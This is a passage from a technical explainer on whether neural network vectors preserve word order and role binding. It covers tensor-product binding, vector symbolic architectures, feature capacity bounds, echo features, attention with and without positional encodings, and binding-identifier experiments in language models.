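Using the role vector itself as the cue saves computing u, but it can mix in the other filler. With the subject's vector (1, 0) as the cue, the first sum gives (3, −1), which is e(cats) + e(dogs). The result is a bag of words, even though the code contains the roles perfectly. In Smolensky's formula for this intrusion, the unwanted filler's share relative to the correct one is the inner product of the two role vectors divided by the squared length of the cue. Here the ratio is 1. If the role vectors were at right angles, it would be 0, and the shortcut would work up to a scaling factor.

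Tensor products don't create role information by themselves. If every filler gets the same role vector r, the sum is

f₁ ⊗ r + f₂ ⊗ r + … = (f₁ + f₂ + …) ⊗ r,

which is the plain sum of the fillers laid out in a grid. With (1, 0) as everyone's role, both sentences become (3, 0), (−1, 0). McCoy and colleagues use this degenerate case as a null hypothesis when they fit tensor products to the internal vectors of trained networks. It fitted poorly for small networks that they had trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters, but well for networks that they had trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order is irrelevant.

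### Keeping the vector small

A filler vector with 300 coordinates and a role vector with 20 produce a grid with 6,000 entries. If a structure is nested and each level multiplies in another role vector, the grid's size grows exponentially with depth.

Vector symbolic architectures compress the tensor product back to a fixed size. In *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience*, Gayler describes a version in which fillers and roles have the same number of coordinates and binding multiplies them coordinate by coordinate. If * denotes this operation, the mixed difference is (a − b) * (r − s), which is the diagonal of the tensor product's grid.

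Because the rest of the grid is gone, this D can be zero, which happens if the two fillers agree in every coordinate where the two roles differ. Suppose each coordinate of each vector is +1 or −1 at random. The fillers differ in a given coordinate half the time and so do the roles, so each coordinate has a one-quarter chance of contributing to D. The chance that no coordinate contributes is 32% with four coordinates and about 3 in 10³⁸ with 300.

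Recovery is simple because such a vector multiplied by itself gives a vector of ones. Multiplying the whole code by the subject's role vector leaves

cats + dogs * object * subject,

where the last term looks like random noise. A readout then searches for the known word closest to the result. This retrieval is approximate, unlike exact unbinding from the full grid, and it has the same kind of crosstalk as retrieval from a plain sum.

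Multiplication isn't sensitive to order either, since cats * dogs = dogs * cats. The roles make the code depend on order, because they treat the two words differently. Wattenberg and Viégas make the same point about a method that binds binary vectors by addition modulo 2. The method has to rearrange one vector's coordinates first, since otherwise the pairs (x, y) and (y, x) would have the same code.

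These methods share a general form. McCoy and colleagues define linearly transformed tensor products by applying a matrix W to the summed grid and adding a constant. They cite proofs that all the major vector symbolic architectures are special cases. Matrix binding is one too. If each role vector has a single 1 in its own place and 0 elsewhere, the grid stores each filler in a separate column, and W can apply a different matrix to each column and add the results. For the whole family, the constant cancels, so D is W applied to (a − b) ⊗ (r − s). If W sends that grid to zero, the collision returns even though the original grids differed.

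### Choosing what to bind

A code can have a non-zero D for every swap within a sentence and still confuse larger structures, because the right roles depend on what the code has to represent. In Smolensky's example with pairs of letters, if the roles are "first" and "second", adding the codes for *ab* and *cd* gives the terms a-first, b-second, c-first and d-second. Adding the codes for *ad* and *cb* gives the same four terms, so the sums are equal whatever φ is, even if it is a tensor product. Fodor and Pylyshyn found the same fault in codes that confuse "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" with "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary".

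One solution is to use a letter's context as its role. For example, *a* can have the role "before b". The pairs *ab* and *cd* then have the terms a-before-b and c-before-d, which differ from the terms for *ad* and *cb*. But Smolensky points out that context roles cause other confusions when the same letters recur in the same context.

Gayler shows that binding the properties of objects together can fail in a similar way. If a little star is little * star and a red star is red * star, their sum is (little + red) * star, which could also describe one star that is both little and red. He solves this by giving each object an identity vector and multiplying all of its properties by it, which keeps the two stars' properties in separate groups. One can compute the identity vector from the object's own properties, by rearranging their coordinates, instead of choosing it arbitrarily.

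Matrices can do the same for nested sentences. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest coding a node of a binary tree as M₁c₁ + M₂c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the codes of its left and right branches, and repeating this up the tree. A word's role is then its path from the root, expressed as a product of matrices. Since M₁M₂ generally differs from M₂M₁, "right branch of the left branch" and "left branch of the right branch" are distinct roles.

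In the sentences about John and Bill, let P mark the patient of a clause, and let M₁ and M₂ mark the first and second clauses. Exchanging Mary and Sally now changes the code by

(M₁ − M₂)P(e(Mary) − e(Sally)),

so for suitable matrices the two beliefs no longer have the same code. The same device distinguishes "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from its reversal. The vector stays the same size however deep the tree is, although the crosstalk increases with the number of words.

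### A nonlinearity before the sum

The original repair, adding a role vector to each word vector, can also work if the network transforms each term before summing them. The usual transformation is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. For a one-dimensional example, let "cats" be 1 and "dogs" be 2, and let the first position add 0 and the second add −2.

| Order | Terms before the ReLU | Sum | Terms after the ReLU | Sum |
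|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats, dogs | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| dogs, cats | 2, −1 | 1 | 2, 0 | 2 |

Here D = 1 − 2 = −1. The ReLU adds the interaction that plain addition lacks. Because its output can't fall below 0, the second position lowers "dogs" by 2 but "cats" by only 1.

The ReLU has to come before the sum. If the network adds the terms first, both orders give 1, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The ReLU also has to set some terms to zero and leave others unchanged. If the second position added 5, every term would be positive, the ReLU would change nothing, and both orders would total 8.

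All these successful codes are sums, so the permutation-invariance argument rules out addition only when each role contributes the same amount regardless of its filler. A researcher who knows only that a network's representation is a sum of vectors knows very little about whether it encodes roles. They also need to know how those vectors vary from role to role.

### Differences too small to use

A non-zero D guarantees that two codes differ, but the difference may be too small to detect in practice. If the object's role vector in the tensor product example were (1, 0.01) instead of (1, 1), it would almost coincide with the subject's. The role vectors would still be linearly independent, so unbinding would still be exact in principle, but the two sentences' grids would be only about 0.03 apart instead of 3.16.

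With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to each entry, and the two sentences equally common, the best possible readout identifies the right sentence about 56% of the time, barely better than chance. The same noise would cause almost no errors with the original role vectors.

The problem also affects the unbinding vector, which must be (1, −100) to cancel a role vector of (1, 0.01) while keeping (1, 0). This multiplies any noise in the second column by 100, so near-failures of the theorem's assumptions can look like actual failures. A network whose roles differ slightly may behave like a bag of words on a test, even though an exact calculation would give two different vectors.

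### A separate feature for every word in every role

The codes so far build each term from a filler's vector and something that represents the role. Role-specific features are simpler because each combination of filler and role has its own vector. If the vectors for the four combinations in a swap are linearly independent, D can't be zero.

Some early networks worked this way, including NETtalk, which Smolensky describes as a system that learned to pronounce written English. Its input was seven letters of text at a time, and it had a separate pool of units for each position, with one unit per letter in each pool. An "a" in third position therefore activated a different unit from an "a" in fourth position. Smolensky classifies this as the "purely local" case of a tensor product, in which filler and role vectors each have a single active coordinate. Role-specific features are thus a special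 case of the tensor product in which no two filler-role combinations share any coordinates.

With 10,000 fillers and 20 roles, there are 200,000 role-specific features. McCoy and colleagues consider it unlikely that language models have learned such a vocabulary (see the first section). Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, call the number needed for natural language "hopelessly large" and add that separate features do not capture how the concepts are related.

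How serious the number is depends on which resource is supposed to run out. If it is room in the vector, capacity results suggest that the objection is weak. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that, for a fixed level of error, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to store m features when at most k of them are present at once and a linear readout has to measure each one.

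Their proof uses random vectors of length one. For d dimensions, every pair of vectors has an inner product smaller than μ in size, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

d = (2/μ²)(2 ln m − ln δ).

Each feature present can then disturb the measurement of another by at most μ, so k of them disturb it by less than kμ. If kμ is one half, a readout can always distinguish a feature with strength 1 from one with strength 0.

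With k = 10, μ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 18,400 dimensions for 10,000 role-neutral features and about 23,200 for 200,000 role-specific ones. The ratio is what matters here, since multiplying the vocabulary by twenty increases the dimensions by only about a quarter. Both figures exceed the 1,600 to 5,376 coordinates of the vectors in the seven language models that McCoy and colleagues studied, but the formula guarantees success for every possible set of ten features, and typical sets need far fewer dimensions.

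The number of dimensions needed depends far more on k, the number of features present at once, than on the size of the vocabulary. Doubling k from 10 to 20 quadruples the number of dimensions the formula gives. Garg and colleagues also prove a lower bound that grows almost as fast as k², so this growth isn't just a result of using random vectors. If the readout can be nonlinear, k log(m/k) dimensions are enough, up to a constant factor. Role-specific features don't increase k, because "cats chase dogs" has three features present whether or not they include the role.

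This encoding can also handle nested sentences. A binary tree with ten levels of branching has 1,024 positions at the bottom, so giving each of 10,000 words one feature per position would take over ten million features. With the same settings, the formula gives about 29,500 dimensions, which is 60% more than for the role-neutral features, although there are a thousand times as many vectors.

The objection is stronger when applied to how a network would learn all these vectors, which the capacity results don't address. If "cats as subject" and "cats as indirect object" are unrelated, the network learns nothing about one from examples of the other. Every combination has to appear in training often enough for the network to learn a vector for it, and the later parts of the network have to learn what to do with each vector. Ten million combinations would include many that no training text contains.

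Shared structure reduces the number of training examples needed more than it reduces the count of stored numbers. In 4,096 dimensions, 200,000 separate vectors contain about 819 million numbers, while matrix binding with 10,000 word vectors and 20 full matrices still needs about 377 million, mostly for the matrices. Every word that appears as a subject helps to determine the one matrix for subjects, so a word that the network has seen only as an object already has a usable code as a subject.

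McCoy and colleagues tested whether trained networks share structure in this way. They left some filler-role pairs out when they fitted their tensor products, and report that for almost all the networks the fit extended to the missing pairs.

### Echo features

A researcher may be unable to tell from a list of features alone whether the network built them from shared parts. In a simple model from Wattenberg and Viégas, a network represents an ordered pair as z = x + Ay, where x and y are each a sparse sum of the same m feature vectors v₁, …, vₘ, and A is a random matrix that marks the second position. By linearity, Ay is a sparse sum of Av₁, …, Avₘ. These vectors are probably nearly orthogonal to the originals, so z looks like a sparse sum of 2m unrelated features.

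Dictionary learning, the method behind sparse autoencoders, would probably find all 2m vectors. The dictionary would contain v₁ and Av₁ as separate entries, although both stand for the same concept in different places. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. A list of three items would produce three versions of each concept, and a tree could produce many more. With 10,000 fillers and 20 role matrices, the dictionary would have 200,000 entries, just as it would if the network had learned 200,000 unrelated features.

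The prediction depends on A moving the vectors far. If A is close to the identity, v and Av nearly coincide, and the dictionary may have a single entry for both. But D = (I − A)(a − b) is then small too, so the roles are hard to distinguish. Echoes therefore tend to be clear when the roles are clearly marked.

Products of feature vectors could increase the number of entries further. If a network binds two sparse sums by a compressed tensor product, each of the m features in one can combine with each of the m in the other, giving m² possible entries. Many combinations would be too rare to find. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture", where each word might be common enough to get its own entry but the combination might not be.

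In an analysis they describe as speculative, Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that echoes would also complicate controlling a network by editing its features. They imagine a layer that adds information about the previous word to the current word's vector, giving tᵢ + Atᵢ₋₁. If v is the direction for toxic content, the new vector can contain v if the current word is toxic, or Av if the previous word was. A researcher who trains a probe only on harmless words that follow toxic ones would find Av. This direction would predict toxicity well in that setting, but subtracting it elsewhere would leave v unchanged. The best intervention might subtract different amounts of v and Av.

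They find some hints of multiplicity in published dictionaries. A catalogue by Trenton Bricken and colleagues has no single feature for English prepositions, but has separate ones for prepositions in scientific writing and in discussions of poetry. This would be equally consistent with a code that combines word class with subject matter and with a network that had simply learned two useful features.

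To tell these explanations apart, Wattenberg and Viégas propose trying to match many redundant features through a single linear transformation. The number has to be large because, in 4,096 dimensions, some matrix will map any 4,096 linearly independent vectors exactly onto any 4,096 others, including vectors for unrelated concepts. A convincing test would therefore fit the matrix on some pairs of suspected echoes and check whether it predicts the remaining ones.

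Zhang and McCoy provide related evidence from sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", in which the subject and object come from a list of 77 occupations and the verb from a list of five. They fitted linearly transformed tensor products to the sentence vectors of six models. From each fit, they built a sparse autoencoder with one feature per filler-role pair, so the features for "actor as subject" and "actor as object" came from the same filler vector.

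These constructed autoencoders accounted for 92% to 99% of the variance in the models' vectors, compared with 97% to 99% for ordinary autoencoders trained on the same vectors. Linked duplicates can therefore describe the vectors nearly as well as freely learned features, as one would expect under the echo hypothesis.

The experiment doesn't show that the freely learned features are echoes, because Zhang and McCoy didn't test whether one linear map connects them. Their measure of feature quality doesn't show this either. It is the probability that a feature is more active when a given filler-role pair is present than when it is absent, and the ordinary autoencoders scored between 73% and 98%. A role-neutral feature for "actor" would score about 99% on "actor as subject", since only about one in 77 of the other sentences has the actor as object. To separate echoes from role-neutral features,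 the measure would have to compare sentences that all contain the actor, half as subject and half as object.

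## Transformers: many vectors, positions and masks

The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a separate vector for each token in every layer. The theorem's first assumption, that later computation receives only one vector, is therefore false of a transformer as a whole. It does hold for a later step that uses only one token's vector, or a single vector pooled from the token vectors.

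Having several vectors doesn't guarantee that the network can distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". Most steps in a transformer process each token's vector separately. Only attention moves information between tokens, and it does so by adding vectors, so the question of whether a sum can preserve word order also applies inside the network.

### Attention as a weighted sum

Let xᵢ be the vector of token i. An attention layer multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The token's new vector is

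yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ).

The inner product qᵢ · kⱼ scores how well token j's key matches token i's query. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. Real models also scale the scores by a constant, run several of these operations in parallel, and add yᵢ to xᵢ instead of replacing xᵢ (a residual connection).

The formula uses i and j only to index the vectors. If we keep token i's vector fixed and rearrange the other tokens, the sums contain the same terms, so yᵢ doesn't change. The weights differ from token to token, but they depend on the tokens, not their positions. Whether attention ignores order therefore depends on which tokens the sum includes and whether anything adds position information to the scores or vectors.

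### Attention in both directions, without positions

Suppose every token attends to every token, and the model has no position information. For simplicity, each token is represented by a single number instead of a vector: 2 for "cats", 0 for "chase", −2 for "dogs" and 0 for the full stop. The attention score between two tokens is a quarter of the product of their numbers, and the softmax uses powers of 2 instead of powers of e.

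"Cats" then gives weights in the proportions 2 to "cats", 1 to "chase", ½ to "dogs" and 1 to the full stop. Its new value is

(2 × 2 + 1 × 0 + ½ × (−2) + 1 × 0) / 4.5 = 2/3.

The same calculation gives −2/3 for "dogs" and 0 for the other two tokens. It doesn't use word order, so "cats" gets 2/3 in both sentences. The layer turns "cats chase dogs." into (2/3, 0, −2/3, 0) and "dogs chase cats." into (−2/3, 0, 2/3, 0).

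A function with this property is permutation-equivariant, which means that reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) proves by induction that this holds for any number of layers, since reordering a layer's inputs only reorders its outputs. "Cats" therefore has the same final vector in both sentences, however many layers the network has, and no probe on that vector can identify the word's role.

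Reordering the input to this kind of attention reorders the list of outputs. The literature often calls such attention permutation-invariant, which is accurate for any one token's output, as the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) explains. Someone who knows which vector came from the first position can still tell that the sentence began with "cats", but the network's later layers cannot use this information because they also treat the list as unordered. Summing or averaging the final vectors gives the same result for both sentences.

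This design fails badly in practice. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained models to fill in masked words using attention in both directions. The models' perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, was about 4 with any of three kinds of position information and 147 with none.

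The loss of word order may not be the only reason for that figure. Tokens that start with identical vectors also finish with identical vectors. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) proves this for image patches. All the masked words in a passage start as the same placeholder, so without positions the model has to make the same prediction for every gap.

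### One causal layer

Models that generate text usually have a causal mask, which restricts each token to attending to itself and earlier tokens. The mask stops the model from using the token it is supposed to predict. It also makes the set of available tokens depend on position, even if the model has no other information about positions.

If attention gives equal weight to every token the mask allows, and there is no residual connection, each token's new value is the average of its own value and those of all earlier tokens. This case isolates the effect of the mask.

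| Sentence | Input | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs. | 2, 0, −2, 0 | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 2, 1.5, 1, 0.75 |
| dogs chase cats. | −2, 0, 2, 0 | −2, −1, 0, 0 | −2, −1.5, −1, −0.75 |

After one layer, "chase" has the value 1 in the first sentence and −1 in the second, because the layer averages it with "cats" in the first and with "dogs" in the second. One causal layer is therefore not permutation-equivariant. But the full stop has the value 0 in both sentences, because its value is the average over all four tokens.

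The collision at the full stop occurs even when the weights are unequal. The last token can attend to the whole text, so its output is a weighted sum over every token, and rearranging the earlier ones leaves that sum unchanged. The example needs the full stop because the last token has to be the same in both sentences. Since a language model predicts the next word from the last token's vector, a model with only one such layer makes the same prediction however the earlier words are ordered.

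Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, points out that the result also covers the linear transformer, a simplified kind of attention that drops the exponential and keeps a running total of the tensor products of values and keys. This total is the same whatever order the words come in, even though it looks as if it should record order, because each word's key comes from the word itself and so can't act as a role.

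### Two causal layers

The second layer recovers the word order. At the full stop, it averages the first layer's outputs, which are 2, 1, 0 and 0 for "cats chase dogs." and −2, −1, 0 and 0 for "dogs chase cats.", giving 0.75 for the first sentence and −0.75 for the second. The averages differ because each word's output from the first layer, unlike its input, depends on which words came before it.

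We can also write the second layer's result directly in terms of the original four inputs:

(25x₁ + 13x₂ + 7x₃ + 3x₄) / 48.

The first word has the largest weight because it contributes to all four of the averages that the second layer combines, while the full stop contributes to only one. Two stacked averages that each ignore order therefore produce a code that depends on order. This is the repair from the previous section in which a word's weight depends on its role. The formula given there for the mixed difference, (c_r − c_s)(a − b), gives (25/48 − 7/48) × 4 = 1.5, which is the gap between 0.75 and −0.75.

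Irie gives the general argument. A causal layer treats the tokens available at each position as a set, and if two texts differ at some position, the sets of first-layer outputs available at every later position differ too. He concludes that causal models with more than one layer are sensitive to every position, but this does not hold for all possible weights. If each token in the first layer attends only to itself, that layer passes on 2, 0, −2 and 0, and the second layer averages these to 0 in both sentences. With two layers, the last token's vector can reflect the order, but whether it does depends on training.

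This exception is relevant to trained models. Irie recalls that in models he and colleagues trained in 2019, the first attention layer attended mainly to the current token and the second attended evenly to everything before it. A model like that would have to recover the order in its third layer or later, but theirs had 12 to 42 layers in the main comparison.

### Explicit position signals

Most transformers also receive position information directly. The original method adds a position vector p(i) to each token's vector before the first layer. As the previous section showed, added role vectors don't prevent the collision in a plain sum, so position vectors don't prevent it in a layer that gives every token equal weight.

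The position vectors work because they also enter the scores, and the exponential turns addition into multiplication. Suppose the score for token j is c(xⱼ) + s(j), where c depends on the word and s on the position. Before the division, token j contributes

exp(c(xⱼ) + s(j)) v(xⱼ) = exp(s(j)) × exp(c(xⱼ)) v(xⱼ).

The position now multiplies the word's contribution, and this kind of interaction prevents a collision. If the full stop gives the four positions weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, a single layer produces 0.75 for "cats chase dogs." and −0.75 for "dogs chase cats."

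Other methods apply position information only inside the attention step. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, describe the main ones. The language model T5 adds a learned number to each attention score according to the distance between the two tokens. ALiBi subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance. Rotary encoding, which the LLaMA models use, rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position.

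Rotation works because the inner product of two vectors depends only on their lengths and the angle between them. If a query at position 7 turns through seven steps and a key at position 4 turns through four, the angle between them changes by three steps, just as it would for positions 103 and 100. If a query and key have length 1 and point the same way before rotation, and each step is 30 degrees, their score is 1 for the same token, 0.87 for neighbouring tokens, and 0 for tokens three positions apart.

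A position signal must also distinguish left from right. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" are mirror images, so "cats" is one step from "chase" and two from "dogs" in both. If each word attends to words on both sides and the scores depend on distance but not direction, "cats" has the same vector in both sentences. A causal mask, a signed distance or a full stop at one end breaks the symmetry.

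### Models trained without position encodings

Irie's argument implies that causal models can do without position encodings, and experiments support this. Haviv and colleagues trained causal language models with 1.3 billion parameters on the Pile, a large collection of English text. Perplexity was 13.10 without position encodings, 13.05 with learned position vectors and 12.51 with ALiBi. The model without encodings was slightly worse in every comparison, but far better than the masked-word model, which had a perplexity of 147.

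Haviv and colleagues also trained probes to predict each token's position from its vector. At the first layer, the probes did no better than chance, but within four layers they could estimate positions. By the middle of the network, they did about as well as probes trained on the model with learned position vectors. The researchers suggest that the mask lets the model determine how many tokens precede each one.

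Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that a single causal layer can compute each token's position if the text begins with a special start token. Suppose each token attends equally to itself and everything before it, and one coordinate of the values is 1 for the start token and 0 for all other tokens. That coordinate of the average is then 1/t at position t, and the rest of the layer can compute t from it. The last token's vector after one layer still doesn't depend on the order of the earlier words, because reordering them doesn't change the last token's own position, and their positions can't affect its vector until the next layer.

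The code 1/t is precise at the start of a text and poor later. It changes by about 0.009 between positions 10 and 11, but by only a millionth between positions 1,000 and 1,001. Haviv and colleagues found that their probes also became less accurate later in the text, as one would expect if the models used a similar code. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) proposes another source of position information, the similarity between the vectors of nearby tokens. Averaging under a causal mask would produce such similarity, since the averages at neighbouring positions share nearly all their terms.

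A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so Haviv and colleagues also shuffled the words before a randomly chosen token and measured how well the model predicted it. The model's average loss, which is lower for better predictions, rose from about 4 to about 11, so its predictions clearly depend on order. But shuffled text is unlike anything in training, so the increase probably overstates how much information the order carries.

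Arithmetic tests whether a model can use order, since 123 and 321 are different numbers with the same digits. *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* (2024) reports that a six-layer causal model learned three-digit addition almost perfectly both with and without position encodings. Removing enough of the residual connections made training fail, which shows that a model may be able to represent order and still not learn to do so.

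Leaving out position encodings can even help with inputs longer than those seen in training. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained small models, of about 107 million parameters, each on one of ten tasks such as copying, sorting and addition. For most of the tasks, they trained on lengths of up to 20 and tested on lengths of up to 40. Across all ten, the models without encodings ranked highest, ahead of those with T5's method, ALiBi, rotary encoding or added position vectors. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) tested a general language model with 1.1 billion parameters and no position encodings on texts longer than the 2,048 tokens used in training. Its predictions got worse, but less so than those of a comparable model with rotary encoding.

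Removing position encodings therefore does not always make a transformer a bag-of-words model. It does when attention runs in both directions, and for the last token of a single causal layer, but not in deeper causal models, which include most large language models.

### Averaging a trained encoder's vectors

Encoders such as BERT use attention in both directions together with position encodings. People often average the encoder's token vectors to get one vector for a sentence. Unlike a fixed word vector, the token vector for "cats" already depends on every other word and its position before the averaging, so "cats" can contribute one vector as subject and another as object, which violates the theorem's assumption of role-neutral terms.

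In the causal example, averaging the four inputs gives 0 for both sentences, but averaging the four outputs of the first layer gives 0.75 for one and −0.75 for the other. The second layer computes this average of outputs at the full stop.

Averaging contextual vectors can still erase the information about which word is the subject and which is the object. If an encoder only adds one fixed vector to every subject and another to every object, a probe can identify the role of "cats" from its token vector, but the average is the same for both sentences. The averages differ only if the mixed difference is not zero.

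Papadimitriou and colleagues could classify subjects and objects from BERT's token vectors even after swapping the two, but this result doesn't show that the average of those vectors also preserves the roles. The direct test is to average the vectors of a sentence and of its swapped version, then check whether the difference between the averages is large enough to use.

Some information about structure lies in comparisons between vectors. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a finding that one can compare two words' vectors in BERT's middle layers to recover how many steps apart the words are in the sentence's parse tree, a diagram of its grammatical structure. Averaging removes the pairs of vectors this comparison needs, so it may lose some of this information even when it preserves the subject and object.

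### Binding identifiers

With several vectors, a model can record that two things belong together by marking both with the same label. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence that language models do this. They gave models short passages stating, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city each person lived in. They proposed that the model marks "Alice" and "France" with one binding identifier and "Bob" and "Thailand" with another, and that it answers a question about Bob by retrieving the country with the same identifier as "Bob".

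The first test of this, on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, replaced the internal vectors at one country's token, while the model ran, with those from the same position in another passage. The model then associated the person with the new country, so the vectors at that token contained both the country and the information needed to link it to the person.

Next, they altered the rotary encodings to swap the positions of the two people's vectors, and the answers hardly changed. Swapping the countries' positions produced a small, gradual shift, which they attribute to a general preference for later positions. So by the time the model answers the question, it is not using token positions to match people to countries.

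The third experiment tested whether the model simply adds identifiers as vectors. The vector at a country would then be f(country) + b(k), where b(k) is the identifier for the k-th pair, and the vector at a person would have the same form. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two identifiers from 500 samples. They then added it to the vectors at one country and subtracted it from those at the other, which should swap the countries' identifiers and leave the countries unchanged. They did the same for the people. Accuracy in the table is relative to the original passage.

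| Identifiers exchanged | Accuracy for the first person | Accuracy for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The last row is the most convincing because the two exchanges cancelled out, as they should if only the match between identifiers matters. If the intervention had simply damaged the vectors, doing it twice should have caused more damage. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

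The identifiers also worked across tasks. In a task with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt removed the identifiers, which reduced accuracy to about the chance level of 0.33. They then added identifiers estimated from other tasks. Identifiers from a task about coloured shapes raised accuracy to 0.71, compared with 0.88 for identifiers from the original task. Identifiers from a task with longer answers raised it to only 0.47. Feng and Steinhardt also describe a question-answering task in which the model binds differently, so the mechanism is not universal.

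The additive form f(country) + b(k) fails when the vectors are added into a single sum, but the model avoids this collision by keeping them separate.

### Longer lists

With many pairs, a label for each pair's order of appearance is not enough. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using lists of up to twenty groups such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea". It distinguishes three ways of finding what someone loves. A positional mechanism retrieves the answer from the group at the right position in the list. A lexical mechanism uses the name in the question to find the group. A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer's own token, which an earlier step has found.

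To separate these mechanisms, the researchers copied the last token's vector from a source passage into a receiving passage. The receiving passage was the list above, with a question about Tim. In the source passage, Ann was in the second group and loved pie, and the question was about her. If the copied vector contains the group's number, the answer should be jam, which is second in the receiving passage's list. If it contains Ann's name, the answer should be ale, and if it contains a pointer to pie, the answer should be pie.

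All three effects occurred. The positional mechanism dominated for the first and last groups but accounted for only about 20% of outcomes in the middle of a list of twenty. Most errors there were nearby groups, as if the group's number were blurred. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula combining the three mechanisms to the average output probabilities of one Gemma model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the formula's similarity to the model's probabilities was 0.95, compared with 0.44 for an exact positional mechanism alone and 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely.

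These results are compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that moving the tokens has little effect, because "position" means something different in each. Feng and Steinhardt changed the rotary encodings after the model had already written the identifiers into the vectors. The positional mechanism uses a group's number in the sequence (first, second or third), which is what a binding identifier records.

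The causal mask explains why models need the reflexive mechanism. In "Tim loves tea", the vectors at "Tim" cannot include anything about tea, because "tea" comes later, although the vectors at "tea" can include information about Tim. So the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by looking for a token that contains both "Tim" and a record of tea. It has to find a pointer to "Tim" and then follow it.

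### Cells for entities and relations

A single label per pair is also not enough when each person has several properties. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) used short stories about three people or objects, each with up to four properties. In one, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. Austin and Berlin both belong to Jose, so the model also has to record which is his birthplace and which is his home.

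Dai and colleagues numbered the entities and the relations in the order each story introduced them, so "Berlin" has entity number 2 and relation number 2. They then used a linear method to predict both numbers from the vector at each city, taken from a middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3. Across thirteen story patterns, the predictions accounted for about 95% of the variation in the numbers. Plotted along the two most predictive directions, the vectors formed a rough grid, with one cell for each combination of entity and relation.

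The numbers could just reflect where each city came in its sentence. To check, the researchers shuffled the order of the properties for the second and third entities while keeping the original numbering. A method fitted to the shuffled stories still accounted for about 80% of the variation in the unshuffled ones, and vice versa. Relations with similar meanings also had similar positions in the grid, so the relation number seems to partly reflect meaning.

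The interventions tested whether the models use the grid. Dai and colleagues asked questions such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", to which the answer is Berlin. Shifting the vector at "Perm" by one relation number made the original answer less likely and the answer for the next relation more likely. Shifting the entity number at "Jose" had the corresponding effect. Disturbing the vectors at the cities along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect.

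The evidence that different subjects share one grid is weaker. For example, a method fitted to stories about cities often did poorly on stories about jobs until the researchers added a correction to each vector. They calculated a separate correction for each cell, so the correction itself can reveal the cell, and they acknowledge that it may do so in part. Their main stories were also synthetic. On real documents, the method worked better for passages that resembled its training examples.

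### Reading features from one token

Many interpretability methods list the features active at one token. In a causal model, such a list cannot include what a word will be bound to later. The vectors at "Ann" are identical in "Ann loves pie" and "Ann loves ale", in every layer, because the sentences don't differ until after "Ann". The absence of what Ann loves from the list at that token is therefore not evidence that the model fails to represent it.

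A list of features taken from the later word may include the binding in a form that is hard to recognise. At "Thailand", the list might contain features for Thailand, for countries and for the second identifier. The identifier feature doesn't correspond to anything in the world. Wattenberg and Viégas describe such vectors as encoding information by reference, and warn that they could look like features with no interpretation. A researcher who discarded the identifier feature as noise would lose the only link to Bob.

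Combining the lists from all the tokens doesn't solve the problem if it discards which features occurred together. The combined list for the passage about Alice and Bob contains two people, two countries and two identifiers, each appearing twice. It would be the same if Alice and Bob swapped countries. The researcher has to keep the lists separate and match the identifiers across tokens.

Dai and colleagues show that this kind of reading can be useful. They used 400 passages in which, for example, a nurse lives in Singapore, a CEO lives in Canada, and the person living in Canada is female. They used the vector at "female" to predict the number of the entity the word described. They were right 95% of the time when the passage fitted gender stereotypes and 94% when it went against them. They estimated from a chart in an earlier paper that asking the model directly gave the right answer in every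 stereotypical case but in only 56% of the others.

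## An image model's summary vector and the question of linear readout

Transformer-based image models divide a picture into small square patches and keep one vector for each, much as a language model keeps one for each token. Many also keep an extra vector, the summary token, for the whole picture. If a later step, such as classification, receives only the summary token, the theorem's first assumption holds. Whether that step can tell a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle then depends on what this vector contains.

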